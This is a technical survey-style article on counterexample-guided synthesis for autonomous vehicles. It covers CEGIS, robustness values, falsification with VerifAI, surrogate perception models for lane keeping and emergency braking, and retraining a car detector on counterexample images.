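# Counterexample-guided synthesis of learned perception and control in autonomous systems

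## The problem and the refinement loop

Counterexample-guided synthesis is an automatic design method in which one program proposes a design and another searches for a situation where that design breaks a stated requirement. The first program then uses the failure to propose a better design. Software engineering researchers devised the method to complete half-written programs. Groups in control and robotics have since applied it to cars, aircraft and drones that steer using information that a neural network extracts from camera images.

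Autonomous vehicles have a perception model, which turns sensor readings into an estimate such as the distance to the next obstacle, and a controller, which turns that estimate into a steering or braking command. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019) observe that engineers usually make assumptions that let them study the two separately. But a controller that is safe with exact measurements can still cause a crash when the perception model misjudges a distance, and a perception model that is accurate on average can fail in the few situations where the controller has no margin for error.

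### The closed loop

Let x stand for the true state of the system, such as a car's speed and its position in the lane. Let e stand for the environment conditions, meaning factors outside that state which alter the camera image: light, fog, the colour of an obstacle. At each time step,

- the perception map h produces an estimate, y = h(x, e);
- the controller π turns the estimate into a command, u = π(y);
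- the dynamics f carry the system to its next state, f(x, u).

The perception map h covers everything between the world and the controller, including the camera and neural network. In Ghosh and colleagues' simulator setup, h combines the renderer that draws the image with the perception software that processes it. The controller has access to x only through h.

This whole cycle is the closed loop. Each command changes the state, and the state changes the next image, so a perception error can have consequences that cannot be found by testing on stored images. An estimate that is half a metre off moves the car away from its line, where the camera's view may be rarer in the training data and harder for the network to interpret.

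A run is the sequence of states, estimates and commands that follows from one starting state under given conditions. The specification φ is the precise requirement that every run must meet. Ghosh and colleagues define it as a set of safe states for each time step up to a fixed horizon. A counterexample is a run that violates φ. Some methods also use the word for a state or set of states that violates a condition needed in a safety proof.

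### Why the specification covers the whole system

Formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving systems correct, require a mathematical definition of correct behavior. Engineers can write one for a circuit or a sorting routine, but for a car detector the attempt becomes circular. The natural requirement is that the network output "car" for every image that shows a car. Stating this mathematically requires defining, in terms of pixels, which images show a car, and that definition would already be a perfect car detector.

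Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that specifying a learned perception component may be impossible and is probably unnecessary, and proposed specifying the end-to-end behaviour of the whole system. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is stated in terms of positions and distances rather than pixels, so a simulator, which has the true positions, can check it on every run.

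This also changes the search space. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) point out in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. Almost all of them are noise that no camera on a road will record. VerifAI, a software toolkit for testing systems with learned components (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*), therefore describes a scene by a modest number of meaningful features, such as the position, heading and colour of each car, and uses a simulator to produce the pixels. The environment conditions e are coordinates in this much smaller space.

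Not every perception error affects whether a system meets its specification. To find the errors that do, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia analyse an emergency braking system with two imaginary classifiers in place of the real one. If a starting speed and distance lead to a violation even with a classifier that is always right, this indicates a fault outside perception. If the specification holds even with a classifier that is always wrong, the network's output makes no difference. The outcome depends on perception only in the remaining cases, the region of uncertainty, so the actual network is worth testing in detail only there.

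### From "for all" to a list of failures

With these definitions, the synthesis problem is to find a design such that the run satisfies φ for all starting states and all environment conditions. The design may be a few controller parameters, the weights of the perception network, or both. The "for all" requirement makes the problem hard, because starting states and conditions form a continuum and no program can try each of them.

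Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) replaces the requirement that a design work in all situations with a finite list of situations, which grows each time a design fails. It is called inductive because the design generalises from examples.

1. Begin with a short list of situations, each a starting state with its conditions. One chosen at random will do.
2. Find a candidate design that meets φ in every situation on the list. If no such design exists, stop: no design of the permitted form solves the problem.
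3. Search the full range of starting states and conditions for a run in which the candidate breaks φ.
4. If the search finds one, add that situation to the list and return to step 2.
5. If it finds none, stop and return the candidate.

Step 2 involves only finitely many situations, and step 3 only one design, so each is easier than the original problem. Each situation added to the list rules out the candidate that failed in it and every other design that fails there. If the search for candidates in step 2 is heuristic, like the gradient-based search from random starting points that Ghosh and colleagues use, then failing to find a candidate does not prove that none exists.

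The loop originated in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, a 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues. The paper describes a language in which the programmer writes a slow but plainly correct version of a function, along with a "sketch", which is a program for the same function with holes in it. One example isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary word, turning 1010 0111 into 0000 1000. The programmer supplies only the form of a fast solution, "NOT (x + ?) AND (x + ?)", and the synthesiser fills the holes with 0 and 1.

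The sketching problem has the same form as the one above. The task is to find hole values that make the sketch give the same output as the specification on every input. This is done with two SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a Boolean formula has a solution. One finds hole values that are correct for the inputs collected so far, and the other searches for an input on which the completed program is wrong.

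The list needed surprisingly few inputs. To synthesise a program that reverses the bits of a word, the loop took 14 rounds for 16-bit words, 27 for 32-bit words and 59 for 64-bit words, although the number of possible inputs rose from 65,536 to about 18 billion billion. The number of unknown bits in the holes rose from 138 to 266 to 522. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found the same roughly linear relation across their benchmarks, with the number of counterexamples depending on how much of the design was open rather than on the number of possible inputs. That is encouraging for a controller with a handful of parameters and endlessly varied surroundings, but it doesn't guarantee speed, since they also found little correlation between the number of rounds and the total solving time.

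Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, used the name CEGIS for a generalised version that handles concurrent programs. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, placed CEGIS in a larger family called oracle-guided inductive synthesis. In this family, a learner proposes designs and sends queries to an oracle, which is any procedure that can answer them, such as a solver, a simulator or sometimes a person. The learner can ask for a counterexample, ask whether a given example is acceptable, or ask for an example that distinguishes between two designs that have both passed so far.

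In their account, this differs from ordinary machine learning because the oracle is part of the solution. People training a classifier usually take the examples as they come, often as random draws from some distribution, but the designer of a synthesis loop chooses the procedure that generates them and can ask for the smallest counterexample, for instance, rather than any counterexample. This choice can affect which designs the loop can learn. If there are infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end.

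Researchers later applied the framework to physical systems. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, credits it to Solar-Lezama and colleagues and lists its uses in control, including the synthesis of digital controllers and of functions that certify a system as stable or safe. He concedes that pairing an imprecise learner with an exact verifier is unintuitive, but adds that it works on a surprising range of problems. A camera in the loop removes the explicit formula that these applications could rely on. The sketching solvers had the whole program as a Boolean formula, but nobody has a usable formula for how a street scene becomes an image and then an estimate.

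### The robustness value

A search for failures goes faster if each run yields more than "pass" or "fail". Signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, supplies the extra information. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia write the requirement for emergency braking as

G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ τ)

where G means "always" and the bracket gives the time span. In words: from time 0 to time T, the distance to the obstacle never drops below τ metres.

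Every such formula has a robustness value for each run, which measures by how much the run meets or violates the requirement. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run is a counterexample. For the inequality dist(t) ≥ τ at a single instant, the value is dist(t) − τ. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time span, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. For the formula "always dist(t) ≥ τ" with τ = 5 metres, a run whose closest approach is 7 metres has the value 2, and a run whose closest approach is 4 metres has the value −1.

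Finding a counterexample thus becomes a minimisation problem. If one run scores 2 and a similar run in dimmer light scores 0.3, the lower score is a reason to try even dimmer light. The score also depends on how the designer writes the formula. When "and" joins a margin in metres to a margin in radians, it compares the two numbers directly, so a poor choice of scale can keep one requirement from affecting the score.

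### Searching for failures and proving their absence

Step 3 of the loop can use either a falsifier or a verifier. A falsifier looks for counterexamples, typically by running a simulator many times, but finding none proves nothing. A verifier tries to prove that a property holds for all cases in a stated model, though it may fail to do so.

Jha and Seshia express the difference through the queries that an oracle can answer. A counterexample query returns either a genuine counterexample or a report that the search found none. The stronger correctness query returns "yes" only if the candidate satisfies the specification, and otherwise returns a counterexample. Published terminology is looser. Ghosh and colleagues call one component a "system verifier", but it runs a falsification procedure, and they declare success when a fixed number of iterations yields no counterexample. How confident one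 can be after such a search is a statistical question.

The simplest falsifier samples conditions at random. In one VerifAI experiment, a learned controller for balancing a pole on a cart failed in 38 of 1,000 randomly sampled settings, so random search soon finds a failure. If failures occupied only a millionth of the space, finding one would take a million runs on average. Some samplers spread their points more evenly than random sampling does. The Halton sequence, for instance, is formed by writing 1, 2, 3 and so on in binary, reversing the digits and placing them after the binary point. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and then further points that fill the largest gaps.

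Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used a related scheme to place 1,000 points in a three-dimensional space defined by a car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, did better with cars in one of the two lanes than with cars in the middle of the road. Inception-v3, a stronger network, made one error at a point surrounded by correct answers, which a sparser search could easily miss.

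Unlike random or evenly spaced sampling, Bayesian optimisation uses the results of completed runs to choose the next one. It fits a statistical model to the robustness values obtained so far, and the model gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried setting. The next simulation tests a setting where a low value looks likely, or where the uncertainty is large enough that the value might be low, and its result updates the model. This suits problems in which each simulation is slow. However, according to Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, samplers with feedback, such as this one, are efficient at producing counterexamples that resemble one another, while samplers without feedback are better at producing a diverse set.

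A search guided by robustness values found their best-known counterexample. A simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind a row of traffic cones, and its controller began to change lanes once a neural network estimated that the cones were less than 15 metres away. The falsifier could vary the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. Nobody had to specify in advance what counts as a correct image of a cone. The falsifier found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the car crashed.

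A verifier has to cover every case at once, and for a moving system it can do this by computing reachable sets. R(0) is the set of all permitted starting states. R(1) is the set of all states f(x, π(h(x, e))) for x in R(0) and any permitted e, and each later set is computed from the previous one in the same way, up to the time horizon. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, every run is safe.

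Exact reachable sets can seldom be computed. Seshia and colleagues note that whether a system can reach a given state is undecidable even for linear hybrid systems, which combine simple continuous motion with switches between modes. Tools therefore usually compute an over-approximation, a larger set that contains the true one and has a shape that is easier to work with. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the system is proved safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may actually be able to reach them, or the over-approximation may have added them. Seshia and colleagues warn that a loose model of road traffic would produce so many of these false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

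Verification also requires the perception map h in mathematical form, whereas falsification can treat the camera, network and simulator as a black box. Proving something about a vehicle with a camera therefore means replacing h with something simpler, such as a bound on its errors, and then checking whether the real map stays within that bound.

### A braking threshold

A small example shows how the loop works on both the perception map and the controller. A car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The controller has one parameter, a threshold p. It starts braking when the estimated distance first falls to p metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. The conditions shift the estimate by e metres, so at a true distance d the perception map gives d + e. Braking therefore starts at a true distance of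 p − e.

The specification requires this distance to be more than 10 metres, so that the car does not hit the obstacle, and at most 15 metres, so that it does not stop needlessly far away. The robustness value is the smaller of the two margins, (p − e) − 10 and 15 − (p − e).

Suppose the list begins with clear weather, where e = 0. Any threshold above 10 and up to 15 passes, and the synthesiser proposes p = 11. The falsifier then tries glare, which makes the obstacle seem 3 metres farther away than it is. The car starts braking at 8 metres and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. To pass under glare, p − 3 must be above 10, so p must be above 13, and the synthesiser moves to p = 14. Next the falsifier tries rain, with e = −2, and the car brakes at 16 metres, which is too early.

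| Threshold | Condition | Braking starts at | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 11 | clear, e = 0 | 11 m | 1 |
| p = 11 | glare, e = 3 | 8 m | −2 |
| p = 14 | glare, e = 3 | 11 m | 1 |
| p = 14 | rain, e = −2 | 16 m | −1 |

To pass in rain, p + 2 must be at most 15, so p must be at most 13. The two failures together rule out every threshold, because no number is both above 13 and at most 13, and the loop stops at step 2. Although a falsifier cannot prove that a design is safe, its counterexamples can prove that no design in a given class is adequate.

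If errors range from a to b, a threshold p works when 10 + b < p ≤ 15 + a, which is possible only if b − a is less than 5. With glare and rain, errors range from −2 to 3 metres, a width of exactly 5, so no threshold works. If the engineers retrain the network until its errors lie between −1 and 2, every threshold above 12 and up to 14 works. With p = 13, braking starts between 11 and 14 metres from the obstacle, and the robustness value never falls below 1. A verifier could prove this from the lowest and highest errors. But if it used looser bounds of −1 and 3, it would have to allow for braking at exactly 10 metres, and the proof would fail even though the car is safe.

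The condition depends on the width of the error band, not its position. A network whose errors always lie between 2 and 6 metres is wrong by 4 metres on average if the errors are spread evenly, yet p = 17 makes it safe because the threshold compensates for a constant bias. No threshold makes the original network safe, even though its errors are centred on half a metre. A team that worked on perception alone and tried to reduce the average error would have no reason to prefer the network with the larger bias. The 5-metre figure comes from the car's speed, its brakes and the specification, while the right value of p depends on where the network's errors lie, so neither part can be settled without the other.

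The designers also have alternatives to retraining. They can limit the car to 8 m/s, where it needs only 6.4 metres to stop and p = 11 works with the original network in both glare and rain. Or they can leave the car and network unchanged, stop claiming that the system is safe in glare, and hand control to a driver when the sun is low. If errors then stay between −2 and 0, any threshold above 10 and up to 13 works.

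## Lane keeping and emergency braking with a learned model of perception error

When a perception network's errors endanger a vehicle, engineers can retrain the network or design a controller that tolerates the errors. Ghosh and colleagues took the second approach. Their method learns a simple model of the perception errors from failed simulator runs, then chooses controller parameters that are safe for every error the model allows. They released it as a preprint in 2019 and presented a revised version at the American Control Conference in 2021. Both versions contain two experiments in the Webots robotics simulator, one with a car that keeps its lane and the other with a car that brakes for traffic cones.

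### The surrogate perception model

To choose safe parameters, a synthesiser needs the set of estimates that the perception map might return in each situation. The real map h has no usable formula, so Ghosh and colleagues replace it with a surrogate perception model, which gives a range of possible estimates for each true state.

The surrogate uses a reduced state z, which a fixed function α computes from the simulator's full state. In the lane-keeping experiment, the full state includes the car's absolute position, the time of day and the target lane on the map. The reduced state contains only the car's distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the road and its speed. H(z) is the set of estimates that the surrogate allows at z.

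The synthesiser also needs dynamics for the reduced state. An expert supplies these as a relation F, which gives the set of reduced states that may follow from z under a command u. F has to be loose enough to include every transition the simulator can make. Since F is given, only H has to be learned.

If H(z) contained every estimate that the real perception map could return, the surrogate could reproduce every simulator run, so a controller that was safe on the surrogate would also be safe in the simulator. But if H(z) contains too many estimates, there may be no controller that is safe on the surrogate. In the braking example of the previous section, no threshold worked when the error band was 5 metres wide. The surrogate therefore has to include the errors that cause accidents but few others.

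### How the loop learns the model

The loop starts with an empty list of failed runs and a surrogate with perfect perception, so H(z) contains only the true value. It then repeats three steps.

1. Synthesis: search for controller parameters with which all of the surrogate's runs meet the specification.
2. Falsification: run that controller in Webots and search for starting states and environment conditions that lead to a violation. If the search finds none within a fixed number of iterations, stop and declare success.
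3. Relearning: add the failed runs to the list, fit a new H to the whole list so that it allows every estimate recorded there, and return to step 1.

Step 1 contains a smaller CEGIS loop, in which a gradient-based search proposes parameters, tests them on the surrogate and revises them. These tests take little compute because the surrogate has two or three variables and no images.

In step 2, the VerifAI toolkit runs a Bayesian optimisation for each safety property. Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization*, give the rule by which such a search picks its next simulation. It takes the setting w with the lowest value of

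m(w) − kσ(w)

where m(w) is the statistical model's prediction of the robustness value, σ(w) is the standard deviation of that prediction, and k determines how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose k = 2. A setting with a predicted margin of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 1.4, while one with a predicted margin of 2.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1 scores 0.5. The search tries the latter, although its predicted margin is larger, because the true margin there could easily be close to zero.

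A specification with several parts is harder to model because its robustness value is the smallest of several margins. This minimum has a kink wherever two margins cross, but the statistical model is meant for smooth functions. The 2018 method therefore fits a separate model to each margin and then combines their pessimistic predictions.

Step 1 is meant to ensure that every surrogate run is safe with the current parameters. If the simulator still produces an unsafe run and F is correct, the perception map must have returned an estimate outside H(z) at some point. Relearning adds that estimate to the surrogate. Regions that no failed run passes through contribute no data, so the surrogate can stay wrong about them as long as its errors there don't lead to unsafe runs.

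Ghosh and colleagues argue that this takes far less data than fitting an accurate model to many random runs, which might never include the critical cases. Because the falsifier tests the whole closed loop, the method can stop once the car meets its specification, even if the surrogate is still inaccurate.

The loop reports failure if the synthesiser finds no parameters that are safe on the surrogate. A safe controller may still exist, because the gradient search may have missed it or H may allow errors that never occur. The loop can also run indefinitely if the falsifier keeps finding violations, since none of the three steps limits the number of rounds. In practice, an engineer has to set a limit and treat reaching it as a failure.

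### Fitting the bounds

Perception error varies with the system's state. A lane detector may be accurate to a few centimetres in most positions but off by a metre in others. A single bound that covered the worst states would be loose for most others, so Ghosh and colleagues fit a separate bound to each group of similar data points.

1. Treat each time step of each failed run as a data point (z, y), which pairs the reduced state with the estimate that the perception map returned.
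2. Group the points with a standard clustering algorithm such as k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
3. For each cluster, find the smallest box that contains its values of z. With one variable the box is an interval, and with two it is a rectangle.
4. For each box, fit a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the estimate.

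The lower bound is a·z + b, where a and b are unknown, and every data point in the cluster must satisfy a·z + b ≤ y. The upper bound has the same form with the inequality reversed. These conditions are linear in the unknowns, so a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can find the bounds quickly.

For example, a cluster might contain the three points (0.4, 0.7), (0.6, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.1), each pairing a true distance from the lane centre with the camera's measurement of it, in metres. The box is the interval from 0.4 to 0.9. Many lines lie above all three points, so the linear program needs an objective to choose among them. The objective chosen for this example is to minimise the sum of the vertical gaps between the line and the points, and a different objective could give different lines.

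The best upper line passes through the second and third points. Its slope is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 and its equation is 0.8 + x/3. It lies 0.23 metres above the first point. The line through the first and second points also lies on or above all the data, but it is 0.35 metres above the third point, so its total gap is larger. The best lower line passes through the first and third points, with the equation 0.38 + 0.8x, and lies 0.14 metres below the second.

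| True distance | Lower bound | Measured | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.70 m | 0.7 m | 0.93 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.86 m | 1.0 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.9 m | 1.10 m | 1.1 m | 1.10 m |

At a true distance of 0.5 metres, which has no data point, the surrogate allows any measurement from 0.78 to 0.97 metres. The synthesiser has to find a controller that works for every measurement in that range.

Boxes may overlap because the algorithm clusters the points by state and estimate together but draws the boxes over the state alone. For example, when cones are 40 metres away, a network might sometimes report 20 metres and sometimes detect nothing. These two kinds of reading form two clusters over the same range of true distances. Where boxes overlap, H(z) is the union of their ranges, so the surrogate allows both kinds of error without also allowing the estimates in between. Where z lies in no box,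 the surrogate still treats the estimate as exact, as it did initially.

### Lane keeping

In the first experiment, a car follows a straight road. It determines its heading θ relative to the road accurately, using a compass, a detailed map and an imprecise GPS receiver. For its distance d from the lane centre it depends on a camera. Conventional image processing finds the lane boundaries, and a regression model turns them into an estimate d̂, which is not always reliable. The steering command is

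u = p₁θ + p₂d̂

and the loop has to find the gains p₁ and p₂.

The car starts within 0.4 metres of the lane centre, with a heading within 0.25 radians of the road's direction and a speed between 15 and 25 km/h. The specification requires it to stay within 1 metre of the centre and, within 4 seconds, to come within 0.3 metres of the centre and 0.1 radians of the road's direction.

With a surrogate that assumed perfect perception, the synthesiser chose p₁ = −0.5 and p₂ = −0.8. Many simulations with uniformly random settings produced no violations, but VerifAI's guided search found some in corner cases. In the failed runs, measurement errors were small when the car was near the centre and well aligned, and unpredictably large elsewhere. On a poster about the work, Ghosh and colleagues report that the loop succeeded at the fifth iteration, with p₁ = −3.93 and p₂ = −0.63. By then the surrogate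 was based on 11 failed runs.

The gain on the camera's estimate fell only slightly, while the gain on heading rose almost eightfold. Their ratio matters because the steering command is zero when θ = −(p₂/p₁)d̂, so the controller steers towards this heading. Suppose the car is at the lane centre but the camera's estimate places it half a metre to one side. With the first pair of gains, the controller steers towards a heading 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, away from the road's direction. With the final pair, it steers towards one only 0.08 radians away, less than 5 degrees. At 20 km/h, a car holding those headings would drift sideways at about 4 m/s and 0.45 m/s respectively, with only 1 metre to spare.

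Ghosh and colleagues similarly explain that the steering law is safe only if |p₂| is small relative to |p₁|, because the error in d̂ is large compared with the error in θ. The specification also makes it easy to keep |p₂| small. The heading may have to improve from 0.25 to 0.1 radians, but the distance from the centre only has to shrink from 0.4 to 0.3 metres. If the car had to finish within a few centimetres of the centre, the controller could not give the camera so little weight.

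### Emergency braking

In the second experiment, a broken-down car blocks two lanes behind a row of traffic cones. A neural network draws a box around the cones in the camera image, and the size of the box gives an estimate d̂ of the distance. This estimate is unreliable, especially at long range. The falsifier can vary features of the scene such as the speed of the traffic and the colour and orientation of the broken-down car.

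Braking as early as possible would keep the car away from the cones, but it would be uncomfortable for passengers and might cause a rear-end collision. Ghosh and colleagues therefore add a second car that follows at the same speed, has full knowledge of the cones and brakes optimally. The specification requires the first car to stop without hitting the cones or being hit by the second.

The controller has two parameters, a trust threshold p₁ in metres and a speed p₂ in metres per second. If d̂ is at most p₁, the car brakes with a deceleration of v²/(2d̂), which is just enough to stop within d̂ metres from speed v. If d̂ is above p₁, the controller uses only the fact that there are cones ahead, not the value of d̂, and slows the car to p₂.

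| Round | p₁ | p₂ | Result in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 m | 7.02 m/s | Rear-end collisions after the network underestimates the distance |
| 3 | 16.5 m | 7.6 m/s | No counterexample found |

With perfect perception many parameter values work, and the synthesiser happened to pick those in the first row. The falsifier then found runs in which the network reported less than 25 metres although the cones were much farther away, so the car braked abruptly and the one behind ran into it. At 10 m/s, for example, a reading of 20 metres requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², the maximum in the surrogate's dynamics, while a true distance of 40 metres requires only half that.

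The second round produced only a few counterexamples, and in all of them the broken-down car was close in colour to the cones. The network again caused the car to brake too early. In the earlier VerifAI experiment with an orange vehicle, a similar confusion made the car react too late. A constant correction to the distance could not compensate for both effects.

The surrogate's reduced state consists of distance and speed, with no variable for colour, so readings from scenes with an orange car widen the range of estimates at the distances where they occurred. This is appropriate because the controller has no access to colour either and must be safe for any colour. The engineers still learn about the colour from the falsifier's record of each scene. VerifAI stores its counterexamples in a table with one column per feature, and Dreossi and colleagues provide ways to analyse this table for features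 that correlate with failure.

In the third round, the falsifier found no counterexamples. With the final threshold of 16.5 metres, the controller ignores the distance estimate over most of the approach, but the car still has enough room to stop. From 7.6 m/s, it needs a deceleration of 1.75 m/s² to stop in 16.5 metres, well below the maximum of 2.5 m/s².

The final surrogate, fitted to 40 counterexamples, also shows that the network may miss the cones altogether whenever they are more than 35.2 metres away. Ghosh and colleagues represent a missed detection as an infinite distance. A car that first detects the cones at 35.2 metres and brakes at 2.5 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 13.3 m/s (48 km/h) or less. Changing p₁ and p₂ cannot raise this limit, so any claim of safety depends on the range of traffic speeds tested.

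### Weak points in the argument

The surrogate treats perception as exact wherever no failed run has supplied data. In the worked example, at a true distance of 0.9 metres it allows only a measurement of 1.1 metres. At 0.95 metres, just outside the box, it allows only 0.95, although no real camera becomes exact at the edge of a box. Inside the box, the lines pass through the outermost data points with no margin, so a slightly larger error in the next run would fall outside them.

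Starting from the assumption of perfect perception gives the synthesiser a candidate controller to test. If the surrogate instead allowed any estimate in unexplored regions, the synthesiser would find no safe controller in the first round and the loop would stop. The surrogate allows more perception error only where a test has failed, so a controller that is safe on the surrogate may still be unsafe in the simulator.

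The fitting procedure ensures that H contains the recorded estimates, but not that the model over-approximates the simulator. According to the 2019 preprint, the model should capture all of the simulator's behaviour only in the limit, as the data grow to cover more and more cases. The poster nonetheless describes the model as an over-approximation of the simulator. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that Seshia co-wrote, also calls the method's abstractions over-approximate and says that they provide formal guarantees.

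An experiment by Miao, Darir and Mitra in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) suggests how much such gaps can matter. They also learn set-valued bounds from data, but their model works in the reverse direction, from an estimate to the set of true states that might have produced it, and the car acts on the most dangerous one. Of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the correction made 33 safe. They attribute the other 12 to bounds that did not fully contain the real behaviour. Perception contracts, the subject of a later section, add a measurement of how often real estimates stay within the bounds. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) aims to build a sound abstraction from sample runs, derive a safety guarantee from it, and check that guarantee against runs from a new environment.

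The surrogate also does not record how often an error occurs. A reading that appeared once in 40 failures widens H as much as one that appears every day, and the controller has to tolerate both. This is appropriate for a requirement that every run must meet, but it can make the controller more cautious than the risk justifies. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats missed detections and measurement noise as random processes, uses stochastic calculus to establish closed-loop stability, and applies the result to adaptive cruise control.

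An expert does much of the design before the loop begins, supplying the dynamics F, the reduced state, its starting range, the specification on it and the form of the controller. In the braking experiment, the controller was already designed to ignore distant readings, and the loop only had to find the distance below which to use d̂. A controller that always braked in proportion to d̂ would have had no such parameter to adjust.

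The braking surrogate also omits the car behind, so its specification requires only that the first car stay clear of the cones, whereas the simulator's specification also covers rear-end collisions. This makes failed runs less informative, because a rear-end collision can occur while every estimate lies within H, and relearning from such a run need not rule out the parameters that caused it. The failures in the first round came from readings that were too short, and on the surrogate a short reading only makes the car stop farther from the cones. Those readings alone would not lead the synthesiser to reject a threshold of 25 metres. Ghosh and colleagues present it as a strength that the final controller avoided rear-end collisions even though the surrogate omitted them, but they add that this took domain expertise in designing the control law.

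Success means only that the falsifier found no counterexample within its iteration limit. The first lane-keeping gains passed many random simulations before a better search found a counterexample, and an even better search might find one for the final gains. In principle, Bayesian optimisation can show that, with high probability, no counterexample exists. This requires the pessimistic prediction of the robustness value to be positive for every setting, and the robustness value to vary as smoothly as the statistical model assumes. The smoothness assumption is doubtful for a detector that can miss the cones entirely after a small change in the scene, and the experiments do not rely on it.

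In the 2021 version, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their approach rests on simplifying assumptions, including the need for domain expertise to design the surrogate, and that finding no counterexamples does not always guarantee that the controller meets its specification. They plan to look for other ways to model perception. In the 2019 preprint, they also proposed designing the perception component and the controller together, which would mean changing the network that both experiments left unchanged.

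## Retraining the perception network: a car detector and an aircraft taxiing system

When the candidate in the loop is the network itself, a counterexample becomes a training image and the synthesis step becomes an ordinary training run. Step 2 of CEGIS requires a candidate to pass every situation on the list, but training only lowers the network's average error over all the images in the set. A retrained network may therefore still fail on the images that engineers added, and it may get worse at images it used to handle. Experiments are needed to find out whether counterexamples make good training data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got encouraging results with a car detector in 2018 and more mixed results with an aircraft in 2020.

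### Road scenes with automatic labels

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) retrained squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in camera images. Data augmentation enlarges a training set without collecting and labelling more photographs. Ordinary augmentation crops, flips or blurs images already in the set, regardless of what the network has learned from them. Dreossi and colleagues instead added only new images that the network got wrong.

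Their image generator turns 14 parameters into a picture. The parameters determine the road background, which cars appear (one to three) and where, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The generator pastes cars from a library of 36 models onto one of 35 backgrounds. For each background, a person marked the area where cars may stand and set the size of a car at the area's near and far edges. The program interpolates the sizes in between. Since the program places the cars, it can compute the correct bounding box for each one, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

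The program then compares the network's boxes with the correct ones. Two boxes match if the area they share is more than half of the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the network finds. An image counts as a counterexample if precision or recall is below 0.75. Scenes contain at most three cars, so a single missed car always makes the image a counterexample. A single spurious box does too, unless the network finds all three cars in a three-car scene, which gives a precision of exactly 0.75.

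### What an error table records

Each counterexample becomes a row in an error table, with one column per feature of the scene. Some columns hold the parameters that produced the image, and others hold descriptions that the generator cannot set directly, such as a car's colour, the direction it faces or the type of surroundings.

For features without a natural order, such as car models and backgrounds, Dreossi and colleagues counted how often each combination appeared among the counterexamples. In one set of 500, a forest road with a white car seen from behind and other cars facing the camera appeared 13 times. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. This is weak evidence, because the counts cover only failures and omit how often the network handled the same combination correctly.

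For ordered features such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis, which treats each failure as a point and finds the direction in which the points spread most. In the same 500 failures, the sideways position of the first car had the largest weight in that direction (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). They interpret these weights in two incompatible ways. When they introduce the method, they say a large weight means that the feature hardly matters, because failures occur across its whole range. When they discuss the 500 failures, they conclude that the network is sensitive to changes in these three features. The first interpretation fits the mathematics better, because if only dark images caused failures, the failures would vary little in brightness and its weight would be small.

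The 2019 paper on VerifAI, in which Dreossi and colleagues built this scheme into their toolkit, lists three ways of choosing images for retraining:

- draw rows from the table at random, which keeps the mix of failures;
- take the k rows most similar to one another, which concentrates the training on one kind of failure;
- use principal component analysis to generate new scenes like those in the table.

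The 2018 experiments combined an analysis of ordered features with counts of recurring combinations. The sampler kept to troublesome combinations, such as particular cars on a particular bridge, and varied brightness and contrast. It produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 samples, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. But a Halton sequence, which uses no feedback, produced 287.

### Results against ordinary augmentation

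Dreossi and colleagues trained the original network on 1,500 generated images, and it reached 98.5% precision and 98.4% recall on 750 others. They then used four sampling methods to find images it got wrong. The methods were uniform random sampling, random sampling with a minimum distance between scenes, the Halton sequence, and cross-entropy sampling, which gradually shifts towards regions that have produced failures. Each method supplied 750 counterexamples for training and another 750 for testing. For comparison, they applied random crops, flips and blur to half of the original training images.

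The following results are for a test set with equal shares of counterexamples from the four methods.

| Addition to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples, uniform random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, Halton | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 counterexamples, cross-entropy | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 750 counterexamples, minimum distance | 76.7% | 88.2% |
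| 250 images chosen with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

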